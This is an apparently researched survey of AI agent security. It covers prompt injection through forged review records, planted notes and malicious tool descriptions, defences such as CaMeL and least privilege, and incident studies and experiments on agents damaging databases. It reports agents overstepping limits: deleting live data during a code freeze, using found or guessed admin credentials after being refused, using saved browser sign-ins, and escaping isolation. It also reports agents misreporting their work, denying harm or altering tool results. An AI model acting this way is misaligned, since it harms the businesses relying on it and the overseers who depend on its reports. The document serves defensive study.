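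Choi and colleagues found that forged data could mislead Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, products from large vendors that can review and merge proposed changes to a company's software. The researchers submitted a malicious change with a description that imitated the record of a finished review. The agents treated the description as proof that they had already inspected the code, and tried to merge the change. All three asked the user for approval first, but the reasoning they displayed relied on the forged review, so the change looked safe. A clerk would face the same problem if an agent asked to issue a refund and, relying on a forged record, reported that it had checked the payments.

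Assistants with access to office messages had similar flaws. When connected to email, ChatGPT and Claude named the wrong sender if a message contained an imitation of a second email. The researchers confirmed that an ordinary member of a Slack workspace could carry out a related attack on Claude Code when it was connected to Slack through an MCP server. These attacks were demonstrations, and the researchers reported them to the vendors before submitting the paper. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports.

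In all these cases the attacker controls only what a tool returns. A malicious MCP server could also attack through a tool's description. For example, a lookup tool's description might include an instruction to put the customer's bank details in every search. The model receives this description even if it never calls the tool, since it is in the input from the start, often in the system message with the instructions the model should obey. The success rates above do not cover such attacks, because Choi and colleagues assume honest tools, and Wallace and colleagues do not let GPT-Red alter privileged files or tool results.

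One precaution is to have a person approve each tool description, keep a copy, and make the harness block the tool if the server later sends different text. This prevents a server from substituting a malicious description after approval, but it doesn't catch a malicious instruction that the reviewer missed.

### Training the model and filtering the text

Developers can train a model to resist planted instructions by putting outside text in a separately marked part of the input and rewarding the model for following only the trusted part. *SecPO* (2026) states that this approach assumes somebody tells the agent which inputs to trust. In a company, it is often unclear which inputs those are. A customer's record comes from the company's own database, but the customer wrote one of its fields. If the harness marks the whole record as trusted, the planted note is marked as trusted too, and if it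 marks the record as untrusted, the invoice numbers the agent needs are in the same category as the note.

Training also works best against attacks like those the model has practised on. Wallace and colleagues describe attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning. In one test, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2 percent of these attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9 percent. When the researchers left whole kinds of attack and task out of the training, GPT-5.6's resistance ranged from just over 50 to 89 percent. These attacks were unusually hard, so the training clearly carries over to new situations, but it is a good deal less effective there.

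Another option is to have a separate classifier scan incoming text. Choi and colleagues tested Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2, which flagged 326 of 935 attacks containing instructions and none of the 108 containing forged data. A stricter filter would also block innocent messages, such as a customer writing "please ignore my last email". The filter that Debenedetti and colleagues tried raised so many false alarms that the agent completed far fewer of its ordinary tasks.

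Output checks can be more reliable when ordinary code performs them instead of the model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defense configurations against more than 20,000 adaptive attacks that tried to extract secrets. Every configuration that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. When application code checked each reply before the user saw it, no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks. Code can search a reply for a known secret, but a wrongful credit note may contain nothing that marks it as wrong. Code can still compare the note's invoice number and amount with the accounts.

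### Keeping the plan separate from the data

CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and others, accepts that outside text may fool a model and tries to keep that text away from decisions. One model writes the plan from the user's request alone. If the plan needs something from an outside text, a second model with no tools extracts it and stores it in a variable. The software attaches a label to each value showing where it came from, and checks a policy before each call. For the double billing, the plan might be:

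```
invoices  = search_invoices(customer)           # source: accounts
duplicate = later_for_same_delivery(invoices)   # source: accounts
if get_payments(duplicate) == 0:
    create_credit_note(duplicate.number, duplicate.amount)
```

The planted note cannot add a step, because the planning model never reads it. If the plan did take an amount from the complaint, that value would carry the label "customer", and a policy could require that every credited amount come from the accounts.

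Choi and colleagues tested CaMeL and other defences with GPT-5.2 on 108 forged-data attacks that they added to AgentDojo:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded (percent) | Tasks completed without attack (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 49.1 | 86.5 |
| Classifier on incoming text | 50.0 | – |
| Fixed plan, carried out by separate agents | 40.7 | – |
| Random codes in field names | 28.7 | 83.3 |
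| CaMeL without policies | 25.0 | – |
| CaMeL, normal mode | 23.1 | – |
| Rules on which calls the agent may make | 22.2 | 81.4 |
| CaMeL, strict mode | 0 | 36.5 |

Against GPT-5.2, AgentDojo's original attacks succeeded in only 0.2 percent of cases with no added defence, and in at most 0.7 percent whichever defence was used. These older attack texts now rarely work, but GPT-5.2 is not immune to planted instructions, since GPT-Red found working attacks against every earlier model in the GPT-5 series.

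Strict mode's zero came with a loss of more than half of the completed tasks. Normal mode follows values as they pass from one step to the next. Strict mode also follows indirect influence, such as an outside text that determines whether a step runs. But in billing, a customer's complaint should influence whether the agent investigates. A system that treats everything after that decision as tainted will block some legitimate work unless someone writes a policy that allows it.

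The 23.1 percent for normal mode comes partly from a bug in CaMeL. The software dropped labels when the second model extracted values, so it treated untrusted data as trusted. Choi and colleagues reported this to CaMeL's developers. The design may still be sound, but the software a company runs can provide the guarantee only if it keeps every label at each step.

### Splitting up the agent's access

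A cruder rule, which needs no labels, is that no single agent should have private data, untrusted content and a way to act on the outside world. Copilot had all three in the EchoLeak case, because it could read the user's mail, some of that mail came from strangers, and data could leave the company. Removing any one of them would have prevented the leak.

The rule fits data theft better than it fits changes to records. An agent that reads complaints and issues credits can lose the company money without seeing anything confidential, so in accounting, untrusted text combined with write access is enough to be dangerous. The company could split the job between two agents. One would read the complaint and fill in a form with fixed choices, such as "possible double billing". The other, which can issue credits, would see only the form and the accounts.

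This keeps instructions in the note from reaching the agent that can spend money, but the form can still contain false information, such as a payment that never happened, if the first agent accepts a forged record. The form should therefore contain only what the customer alleges, and the second agent should look up anything the accounts can confirm. The split also makes the pair less useful for complaints that fit none of the form's choices, which would have to go to a person.

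### Can injection be prevented?

David C doubts that a complete fix is possible because nothing separates instructions from data. The adaptive attacks add a practical reason for pessimism, because models that are better at resisting attacks are also better at generating them. When Kurakin and colleagues replaced their weakest Gemini attacker with the strongest, the share of scenarios in which a model withstood 150 attempts, averaged across the seven models, fell from 42.1 to 23.1 percent.

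A reliable model may still be possible. Gemini 4 Argon resisted the three weaker Gemini attackers in every scenario for 150 attempts, and OpenAI's training has made successful attacks much rarer within months. Wallace and colleagues hope that each stronger attacker will help to train a stronger defender, though they call robustness "far from solved". A company has to decide what access to give an agent before this is settled, and it would be unwise to grant access that is safe only if the model reliably resists attacks.

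David C gives the system-design answer, which is to use ordinary code to limit what a fooled model can do. The difficulty then lies in writing those limits. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) notes that CaMeL and similar systems define their guarantees over existing policies, and raises the question of where those policies come from. Choi and colleagues consider good policies hard to write for agents with many tools, and know of no practical way to generate them accurately.

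In the double-billing case, a few lines of code would prevent much of the harm. The harness could allow a credit only for the customer in the open case, only once per invoice, only if no payment has arrived, and only if another invoice has the same delivery number. An attacker who planted a note requesting a year of credits would then get, at most, credits for invoices that look like duplicates in the company's own accounts. Nobody could write such a short list of rules for an assistant that reads all of an employee's email and may have to do anything the employee asks.

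## Incident records and surveys from deployed agents

In some of the best-known losses from agents in use, nobody attacked anything.

In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit, which sells software that builds applications from plain-language requests, deleted the live database of the company SaaStr. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes how it happened. The main protection was the user's instructions: the user had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission. But the agent's task seemed to need a database change, its credentials worked on the live system, and its development work shared a database with the live site. After the deletion, the agent misreported what it had done.

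Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion and promised the user a refund. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) point out that the refund was only a goodwill gesture. They add that the business terms OpenAI and Anthropic published in mid-2025 cap liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. A company that loses its ledger could therefore be owed much less than the ledger was worth.

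In February 2026 Anthropic's Claude Code deleted the live systems of DataTalks.Club, an online community for people who work with data, by running the command "terraform destroy". Terraform sets up and removes cloud servers and databases, and it keeps a state file listing the ones it manages. The command removes everything on that list, so it is safe for a temporary copy but disastrous if the list includes the live site. Wang and colleagues classify the case as a wrong target and recreated it with an old state file. Alexey Grigorev titled his account of the loss *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, blaming himself rather than the agent.

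Both agents used access that somebody had given them. The accounting equivalent would be an agent that has to delete a practice company's invoices, using a login that also works for the real company.

Headlines about such cases are often wrong in some detail. Wang and colleagues checked 253 reported incidents against the most detailed source available and corrected 76, usually changing a number, a date or the name of a model. In two cases the source contradicted the report. In one of these, an agent had reportedly deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error. The cause can also remain disputed. Journalists blamed an Amazon cloud outage on an AI coding tool that deleted and recreated an environment, while Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls. Both could be true, since a tool can delete only what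 its access controls allow.

### A registry of published failures

Kumar and colleagues built the Agent Incident Registry to separate real losses from demonstrations. They searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates. After merging duplicates, they had 487 records covering 2022 to early September 2026. Each record includes a word-for-word quotation from a source that the researchers could open. They set aside another 52 leads that lacked this support. A quotation proves that someone made a claim but not that the claim is true, and 30 of the records rely on second-hand reports.

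One person labelled the records and a second checked every label. The second reviewer could see the first one's choices, so the study does not measure how often two people would agree independently. The researchers disclose a conflict of interest, as their employer sells security products for agents.

The labels cover who acted, how the event became public, and whether it caused realized harm, meaning that a real party suffered a consequence. A successful attack on a live product, such as EchoLeak, doesn't count as realized harm if nobody was hurt.

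| How the event became public | Records | With realized harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure of a weakness | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

In 336 of the records, a system built on a generative model took the action itself. Of these, 81 involved realized harm, or 24 percent. It would be easy to quote this as the share of agents that cause harm, or the share of agent errors that do. But the registry has no record of the millions of runs in which an agent did its job, so 24 percent isn't a failure rate. It is an average over the ways in which events become public:

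```
realized share = Σ_c (n_c / n) · r_c
```

Here n_c is the number of records that became public in way c, n is the total, and r_c is the share of those n_c records with realized harm. In the full registry, r_c is 84 percent for attacks in the wild and 95 percent for failures without an attacker, but only 1 percent for disclosures and 3 percent for demonstrations. The average therefore depends mostly on how much security researchers publish. A single research site supplied 75 of the 336 records, none with realized harm. Excluding that site raises the overall share to 31 percent (81 of 261) without any change in how dangerous the agents are. Excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40 percent.

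The same problem affects comparisons between levels of autonomy. Among the 336 records, realized harm occurred in 8 percent of those where the agent needed approval for important steps and in 54 percent of those where it was fully autonomous. This gap is weak evidence that approval prevents harm, because the two groups contain different kinds of records. Of the 25 records with approval, 23 were disclosures or demonstrations, which almost never involve harm, while more than half of the fully autonomous records were real attacks or accidents. When Kumar and colleagues gave every group in the full registry the same mix of records, the shares with realized harm were 41 percent with approval and 45 percent with full autonomy. Approval may well prevent harm, but there are too few real cases with approval to tell.

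The full registry lists 92 failures without an attacker, but it also covers physical machines that use no generative model and cases where a person acted on an AI's answer. Among the 336 records closest to the agents that companies connect to their systems, only 38 are failures without an attacker, and somebody suffered harm in 34 of those.

Even so, these cases expose a gap in the standard tests. Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent, the early test set of planted instructions. All 1,054 InjecAgent cases need an attacker, and they correspond to only three of the registry's 12 kinds of system: office assistants, browser agents and coding agents. An agent could resist all these attacks and still delete a live database by mistake. To test for such mistakes, researchers would have to vary the workload, the state of the records, the permissions and the means of recovery,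 without any hostile text.

The public record provides little evidence about which safeguards work. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't report how any control performed, and the registry has no information on the level of tool access for any record. News reports also rarely cover successful controls, such as an accounting system refusing a wrong credit note.

### How often the files came back

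Lost files are better documented than lost database entries, because people whose coding agent destroys their work tend to complain where its developers will see it. For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. About 70 percent came from GitHub, where programmers report faults. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed the agent's labels.

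Of these reports, 158 described confirmed harm and 49 a demonstrated attack. In those 207 cases, agents most often overwrote files (44 percent) or deleted them (39 percent), and the rest leaked secrets such as passwords. In 42 percent, the harm extended beyond the project the agent was working on. One agent, told to delete a file named "~", deleted the user's whole home directory because "~" is also shorthand for that directory.

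Among cases where the reports made clear how much could be recovered, the user permanently lost everything affected in 23 percent and some of it in 17 percent, or 40 percent in total. Another 29 percent took a lot of work to repair, for instance from backups, and 31 percent were easy to repair. The true share of permanent losses is probably lower, because people are less likely to report a loss they can undo with one command. Programmers also tend to keep old versions of their files, so recovery is easier for them than for an office with a single copy of its customer notes.

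Where the agents' reaction to the harm they had caused was known, 68 percent carried on as if nothing had happened, 21 percent acknowledged the harm, and 11 percent gave a false account, such as invented test results. Users noticed at once in 83 percent of cases, but this figure probably overstates how often they notice damage quickly, since damage that nobody notices doesn't get reported. A credit note against the wrong invoice, for example, is easier to overlook than a missing project folder and might go unnoticed until the customer complains or an auditor finds it.

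Zhong and colleagues also looked for causes in all 290 reports and often found more than one. The model was a cause in 168, most often because it took an action that didn't match what the user wanted. The harness was a cause in 218. A common fault was that developers had restricted the built-in tool for reading or deleting files but left the agent a command line that could do the same thing. In 28 reports, the harness had dropped the user's instruction from the model's input when it shortened a long session to save space, so even a better model could not have followed it.

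### Rebuilding the incidents

An incident report usually names a cause, but a single event can't show that the cause made the difference. The agent might have deleted the database anyway, or a current model might never do it. Wang and colleagues built a system called ROGUE-AI to test this. It treats each report as a claim that a hazard H made a harm more likely, and estimates the size of the effect for a model M:

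```
τ_M = Pr[harm | H present] − Pr[harm | H removed]
```

AI agents find the reports and build two offline versions of each incident, one with the hazard and one without. An agent from another vendor reviews the build, and ordinary code checks the files or records afterwards for harm.

In the Replit version, a user asks the agent to fix a broken search during a code freeze. According to the project's documentation, the test and live systems share a database. Running the tests is a normal way to check a repair, but here the first step of the tests recreates a table, which wipes 1,206 live records. In the control version, the tests use a temporary database.

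On average, five models wiped the live records in about half of their runs with the shared database, and in none of the 15 control runs. The shared database was therefore enough to cause the loss. But the results varied widely. GPT-5.6-luna did no damage in 60 further runs, and Codex and Claude Code both asked for permission first in the same test. The reconstruction of the Replit incident is also partly a guess, since the researchers could not see Replit's logs.

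Wang and colleagues built 108 such replications from 96 incidents. The five models caused harm in 18 to 33 percent of runs with the hazard present and in at most 1 percent of runs without it.

| Runs with harm, hazard present (percent) | No attacker | Any attacker | Instructions planted in data | Malicious tool or package | All 108 replications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 20 | 16 | 7 | 49 | 18 |
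| GPT-5.6-sol | 24 | 26 | 9 | 73 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 | 13 | 0 | 62 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31 | 32 | 22 | 62 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 29 | 37 | 28 | 67 | 33 |

The paper reports that ROGUE-AI reproduced 89 percent of the incidents it rebuilt, but that figure combines two rounds of testing. In the main experiment, at least one of the five models caused the harm in 57 of the 108 replications, or 53 percent. The researchers then reproduced another 39 by trying older and weaker models and correcting some of the builds, for instance by adding a product feature that the original report had left out. In 23 of those 39, only an older or weaker model made the mistake, including a cryptocurrency agent's accidental transfer of $441,000. So a little over half of these failures readily recur with fairly recent models, and some of the others look like mistakes that such models no longer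 make.

A failure that did not recur could still be a risk. Each model ran each version only three times, for 15 runs in all. If the true rate of harm were 5 percent, all 15 runs would be free of harm 46 percent of the time (0.95^15 ≈ 0.46). At that rate, an agent that handled 200 complaints a day would cause harm about ten times a day.

The builds also add uncertainty. When a different model rebuilt 11 incidents without seeing the original builds, the two versions had the same result for whether the incident recurred in only six. The pooled rates of harm were almost the same, so they are more trustworthy than the result for any one incident.

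All five models did more damage without an attacker than when they read planted instructions. Wang and colleagues emphasize this because defences against injection have nothing to detect when there is no injected text. But if malicious tools also count as attacks, three of the five models did more damage with an attacker than without one. A company that installs MCP servers from strangers therefore still faces a risk from attackers.

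The two catalogues also differ on how much real harm involves an attacker. Wang and colleagues count 62 of 72 harmful incidents without one, compared with 34 of 81 in the registry's group of 336. Different inclusion rules may explain much of the gap. Wang and colleagues leave out agents that did what a malicious owner wanted and list attack campaigns from threat reports separately, whereas the registry puts attacks in the wild, successful or not, in one group. Accidents are a substantial part of the harm on either count, but whether they are most of it depends on those rules.

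### Why the agents went ahead

The setting mattered far more than the choice of model. Differences between the replications accounted for 75 percent of the variation in harm, while differences between the five models accounted for 2 percent. These percentages would be different with a wider range of models. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12 percent of runs on the 63 replications it could complete, compared with 15 to 35 percent for the other five.

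Wang and colleagues investigated why agents took harmful steps by returning to the moment just before the step in 208 runs, changing one thing at a time, and having the model choose again several times. At least one change removed the harm in 118 runs. The most common causes were that the task called for the step and that the agent had not seen the hazard. In another 42 runs, information about the hazard was available to the model and no change helped. All but five of these runs used Gemini 3.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

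Warnings helped if they were specific. On the replications that the models failed most often, harm occurred in 85 to 98 percent of runs without a warning. A note after each tool result that named both the danger and its consequence cut this to 1 run in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and to at most 62 percent for the others. A note that left out the consequence left harm at 58 to 82 percent, and repeating the user's rule left it at 67 to 80 percent. In the double-billing case, "invoice 1042 is part-paid" would probably do less than "invoice 1042 is part-paid, so a full credit will refund too much". Somebody has to know about the hazard to write the warning, and at Replit and DataTalks.Club apparently nobody had thought of it.

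Some checks in ordinary code did better. In one replication, an MCP tool changed its description after a person had approved it. Harm followed in 15 of 16 runs when approval depended on the tool's name, and in none of 16 when the harness checked that the description had not changed. Asking a simulated user to confirm actions prevented all the harm in the replications that used it. With confirmation, GPT-5.6-luna completed only 7 of 27 tasks, compared with 94 of 234 without a defence. The other four models completed a larger share of their tasks with confirmation than without.

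Code also identified harm more reliably than the agents' own reports. Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its closing message in 77 of 136 harmful runs, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 18 of 49. Logs also need protection from agents. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation by the evaluator METR, which found that agents had altered what their tool calls returned in about 7 percent of the transcripts it reviewed. A company that wants to find out how a wrong credit note was issued should therefore rely on the accounting system's own log, which the agent should have no permission to edit.

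Agents can also cause incidents by reading data. Australia's government began an inquiry in September 2026 because an OpenAI agent had got into official health websites, one of which held Medicare statistics. In 14 of 15 runs of a rebuilt version of the incident, the five models used a sign-in saved in the browser to enter the restricted part of the site. They did so in none of the 30 control runs. Office computers hold many saved sign-ins, and an agent working through an employee's browser can use all of them.

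### Surveys of companies

Incident records leave out incidents that companies don't disclose. Surveys can capture some of these by asking in confidence. Kelly (2026), in *88% of UK firms have had an “agentic security incident”*, reports a ServiceNow poll of cybersecurity leaders in which 88 percent of UK firms had experienced an agent-related security incident in the past year. Only 36 percent of respondents said they could contain one within 24 hours.

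The poll has national editions. IT Finanzmagazin's *ServiceNow-Studie warnt vor Sicherheitsrisiken durch unkontrollierte KI-Agenten* (2026) reports 92 percent for Germany, and Jagran's *भारतीय कंपनियों पर मंडरा रहा नया खतरा* (2026) reports the same figure for India, from a survey of 500 security heads. With 500 answers, chance would move the Indian figure by only two or three points. The results depend much more on what respondents counted as an "agent-related security incident", which could be a deleted ledger or a planted instruction that the agent ignored.

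Other surveys suggest that the results depend heavily on the question and the sample. DIGIT's *Half of Firms Report AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026) takes its headline figure from research by the software company Gravitee. The Cloud Security Alliance found that 65 percent of organizations had had at least one agent-related incident in a year. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports the same percentage from the research firm EMA, which asked instead about agents acting beyond their intended scope. The highest figure comes from a survey by Economist Enterprise, in which 98 percent of organizations had suffered a "disruptive" incident, according to AAP. All of its more than 800 respondents already ran live agents.

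Many of the sponsors have something to sell. ServiceNow offers access control for AI agents. The data-recovery company Rubrik supported the Economist Enterprise survey, and The Paypers reports that Token Security commissioned the Cloud Security Alliance's online survey of 418 IT and security professionals. A sponsor can get a high number without falsifying anything, by defining an incident broadly and surveying people whose job is to worry about incidents.

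Even an honest 92 percent could describe agents that rarely fail. In Germany, 54 percent of the firms in ServiceNow's poll ran between 100 and 999 agents, and another 29 percent ran more than 1,000. Suppose each agent had a 1 percent chance of an incident in a year, independently of the others. For a firm with 250 agents, the chance of at least one would be

```
1 − 0.99^250 ≈ 0.92
```

A firm with one trivial incident and a firm with fifty serious ones give the same answer when asked whether they have had an incident, so questions about consequences are more useful. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 43 percent of the organizations with incidents, or about 28 percent of all respondents, reported disruption to their operations.

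A vendor's survey is better evidence about how companies manage their agents than about incidents, because a security chief can answer questions about management without deciding what an incident is. Only 59 percent of the German security teams had a complete, current list of their running agents. In India, 19 percent of firms had named one person as accountable for agent security, and 30 percent automatically blocked agents from starting work until they passed a security check. Respondents may have overstated these controls, since they are responsible for them. The answers also cast doubt on the incident figures, because a security team can't count the failures of agents it doesn't know about.

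## A controlled experiment on database damage: model, permissions and recovery

The same command can be harmless or cause permanent loss, depending on the database, the permissions of the account that sent it, and the backups. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) varied all of these along with the model. The Replit and DataTalks.Club losses were among the incidents that prompted their study. Arguments about a deleted database tend to focus on whether the agent should have known better.

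The researchers preregistered the experiment, publishing seven hypotheses and the rules for judging them before the main runs. Three hypotheses met their rule, each with a serious qualification. Many of the more informative results come from analyses the researchers added after seeing the first tables, so these are better treated as leads than as tests.

### Scripted mistakes and live agents

In the first layer of the study, a script, with no model involved, made 22 typical mistakes on four relational database engines: PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite. These programs store data in tables and take commands in SQL. The mistakes included dropping (deleting) a table, changing every row instead of a few, and running a cleanup meant for test data on live data.

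The second layer consists of 9,468 trials with live agents on nine engines: PostgreSQL, MySQL, SQLite, and six built for jobs such as analytics, message streams or search (ClickHouse, Cassandra, MongoDB, Valkey, Kafka and OpenSearch). Most of the runs used four small open-weight models: Qwen3.5-9B, Granite-4.1-8B, Ministral-3-8B and Gemma-4-12B.

Every engine held the same data for an invented shop, split into a live ("production") area and a test ("staging") area. The researchers marked every fiftieth production record as protected. After each trial, a program compared the data with its earlier state. The main outcome was permanent loss, defined as a protected record being missing or altered when the task did not require it, with the engine's own recovery methods unable to restore it.

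The experiment had these settings:

- **Out of the box:** the agent uses the account from the vendor's quickstart guide, which on most engines can do anything.
- **Least privilege:** the agent's account can read and change records but, on most engines, cannot drop or empty whole tables. The researchers built these accounts from each vendor's documentation.
- **Denylist:** a filter in front of the full-power account blocks commands that match dangerous patterns. Only the scripted layer used it.
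- **Recovery:** the engine has either its default protection or the vendor's minimum backup. The live agents ran only with the defaults.

Eight of the 12 core tasks contain a hazard that the prompt doesn't mention, and the other four are controls, such as marking an order as shipped. In one hazardous task, the agent must free some space on a disk that is 95 percent full. In another, it must repair a nightly revenue report that fails because five orders have negative totals, and it could do so by deleting the orders. A third asks for a summary of recent support notes, one of which contains an instruction for automated assistants to delete every cancelled order and not mention it.

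### What the scripts showed

Kaya and colleagues predicted that at least 30 percent of the 21 scripted mistakes would end differently on different database engines, but only one did. In that case, the script dropped a table inside a transaction, a group of changes that the engine can cancel together, and then cancelled the transaction. PostgreSQL and SQLite restored the table, but MySQL and MariaDB had already made the deletion final. None of the four engines could undo a mistake by default once it was final.

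With the vendor's minimum backup, permanent loss fell from 17 of 21 mistakes to none on PostgreSQL, from 18 to none on MySQL and MariaDB, and from 15 of 17 to none on SQLite. This met the prediction about backups, but it mainly confirms that the documented procedures work, because the researchers made each backup just after loading the data and no real business activity took place between the backup and the mistake. On MySQL and MariaDB, an administrator account that one of the mistakes had created survived the restore, so a company would have to check for such accounts separately.

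The scripts also compared least privilege with the stronger of two denylists. This comparison covered only mistakes that caused permanent loss under default settings, and it excluded SQLite because SQLite has no user accounts.

| Kind of mistake (cases) | Least privilege prevents (percent) | Denylist prevents (percent) | Both together (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping tables or other objects (12) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
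| Deleting many rows (12) | 25 | 50 | 50 |
| Updating many rows (6) | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Changing a table's structure (9) | 100 | 67 | 100 |
| Dropping a table with a found password (3) | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Running a staging cleanup on production (3) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Commands written to evade the filter (3) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Least privilege beat the denylist by the preregistered margin only for changes to a table's structure. That result follows from how the researchers defined the least-privilege accounts, which can't make such changes at all. The denylist scored perfectly on mass updates for a similar reason. Those mistakes were all updates without a condition, which one of the denylist's rules blocks, and the same people wrote the denylist and the mistakes in the same week.

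The row about staging is more useful to a company because a cleanup aimed at the wrong area consists of ordinary deletes, which the account's permissions allow and the filter would not block.

### What the live agents destroyed

Each engine except SQLite had 432 core trials per permission setting. The last two columns below exclude a spare copy of the orders table that the shop kept beside the original. Kaya and colleagues made this distinction afterwards.

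| Permanent loss (percent of trials) | Out of the box | Least privilege | Original records, out of the box | Original records, least privilege |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| ClickHouse | 3.9 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| MongoDB | 6.9 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| OpenSearch | 10.9 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Kafka | 11.3 | 0 | 3.2 | 0 |
| Valkey | 13.2 | 0.2 | 11.1 | 0 |
| PostgreSQL | 13.7 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
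| MySQL | 15.3 | 6.9 | 7.2 | 6.7 |
| SQLite | 15.5 | – | 6.2 | – |

Agents lost protected records in 14.4 percent of the out-of-the-box trials on Cassandra before recovery, slightly more than on PostgreSQL. But Cassandra saves a snapshot before it empties or drops a table, and restoring those snapshots undid every loss. ClickHouse had the highest loss before recovery, at 15.7 percent. It keeps a dropped table for 480 seconds. The test tried to recover the data within seconds of the mistake, but an administrator who noticed after ten minutes would have been too late. The researchers failed to record recovery attempts during the original runs on these two engines, so they replayed the agents' commands later to get these figures.

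With default settings, 392 trials across all nine engines ended in permanent loss. In 215 of them, the agent destroyed only the spare copy of the orders and left the originals intact. Most of these 215 came from a task that listed the five tables the shop's software uses and told the agent to remove anything else. The spare copy was not on the list, so the agent was following the prompt when it deleted it. Losing a backup can be serious, but it is a different kind of failure from deleting the only record of a sale.

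No agent changed anything in the 612 trials that mentioned a code freeze, but the task was only to count cancelled orders. Replit's agent had a job that seemed to need a database change, so the result offers limited reassurance about cases like that.

### What least privilege changed

Least privilege greatly reduced the main outcome on six of the eight engines that support it. The benefit looks much smaller when the spare copy is excluded and only original records are counted. On PostgreSQL, original records were lost in 21 trials with full privileges and in the same number with the restricted account. With the restricted account, the count fell from 31 to 29 on MySQL, from 14 to 13 on OpenSearch and from 17 to 15 on ClickHouse.

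On these four engines, the restricted accounts can still delete or alter individual records, as most business software must. Those permissions were enough for the planted support note to cause data loss. On PostgreSQL, 11 of the 21 losses under either account came from that note. Agents also sometimes responded to a refused command by trying another. In the disk-space task, agents whose attempt to empty or drop a table failed went on to delete rows from the same table in 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL.

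The restricted accounts worked much better on Valkey and Kafka, where they had no permission to run the operations that had done the damage. On Valkey, these were mostly commands that wipe an entire database. Kafka's vendor doesn't document a ready-made role for applications, so the researchers designed one that can't delete individual messages either.

The percentages are less certain than 432 trials would suggest, because the trials cover only 12 tasks in three wordings each, and repeating a trial with a different random seed gave the same permanent-loss result 94 to 96 percent of the time. When the researchers allowed for this, the 95 percent interval for MySQL's loss in its default configuration widened from 12–19 percent to 7–25 percent. With so few independent tasks, no single engine's change in original-record loss passes a strict task-level test. The mechanism on Valkey is still clear,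 since two staging tasks caused 42 losses with full permissions and none when permissions were restricted.

### Did the database matter more than the model?

The fourth hypothesis was that attempted damage would vary more between engines than between models. An attempt meant any destructive command, whether or not it worked. The researchers took the highest rate minus the lowest in each group and divided one spread by the other:

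```
engines:  62.04 − 35.88 = 26.16 points
models:   56.38 − 50.00 =  6.38 points
ratio:    26.16 / 6.38  ≈ 4.1
```

This met the preregistered rule, but the measure counted deletions the user had asked for and missed some commands that change data on Valkey and OpenSearch. A later recount that included those commands lowered the ratio to 2.9. On the hazard tasks alone, the ratio was 1.9, with an interval of 0.9 to 5.2, so the models might have mattered just as much as the engines. Nine engines will also tend to show a wider range than four models even if both matter equally.

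The ratio for permanent loss was only 1.1. With default settings, Granite lost protected records in 3.0 percent of trials and Gemma in 16.8 percent, a range about as wide as the one between database engines. A company would therefore have reason to consider both which of these models and which of these databases it uses.

Some of the variation between engines also reflects how well the models could operate them. On Kafka, MongoDB and Valkey, the models completed only 8 to 26 percent of the control tasks out of the box. They sent SQL to systems that don't accept it, or wrote malformed requests. Failing these tasks didn't make the models safe, because wiping a database takes one short command and no knowledge of its contents.

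### Found passwords and missing reports

Kaya and colleagues left an administrator's password in one of the shop's tables to test whether an agent would use it when asked to remove a staging log that its own account lacked permission to drop. No agent found the password in 288 trials, so the preregistered test could not show whether agents would refrain from using it. In 127 of those trials, however, the agent tried to log in under administrator names it had guessed, and the database engines rejected every attempt.

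The password appeared in a tool's output during other tasks in 106 of the 4,032 least-privilege trials in the main set. The agent used it in 24 of them, nearly always after being refused an operation. Qwen used it in 20 of the 70 trials where it saw the password, and Gemma in 4 of 34. In 18 of the 24 cases, the agent used it to change a table's structure, which the user had requested but the agent's own account could not do. Two cases led to permanent loss. Rules on the agent's own account cannot prevent this, because the agent logs in with a valid administrator account.

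The researchers also compared the agents' closing reports with the actual changes. They had predicted that more than a quarter of damaging trials would end with a missing or misleading report. An automatic check found 172 out of 739 (23 percent), too few to support the prediction. The researchers then read the 49 written reports that the check had marked as wrong and found that 23 were accurate, which leaves 149 trials (20 percent) with a missing or misleading report.

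In 123 of those, the agent wrote no report, almost always because it had reached its limit of 15 turns, so a higher limit would probably help. Only 26 of the 616 written reports, or 4 percent, missed or denied the change, although the researchers did not reread the reports that had passed the check. Several of the false reports concerned Valkey, where the agent said it had wiped the staging database but had actually wiped production. Such a mistake, though honest, is as unhelpful as a lie to someone deciding which data to restore.

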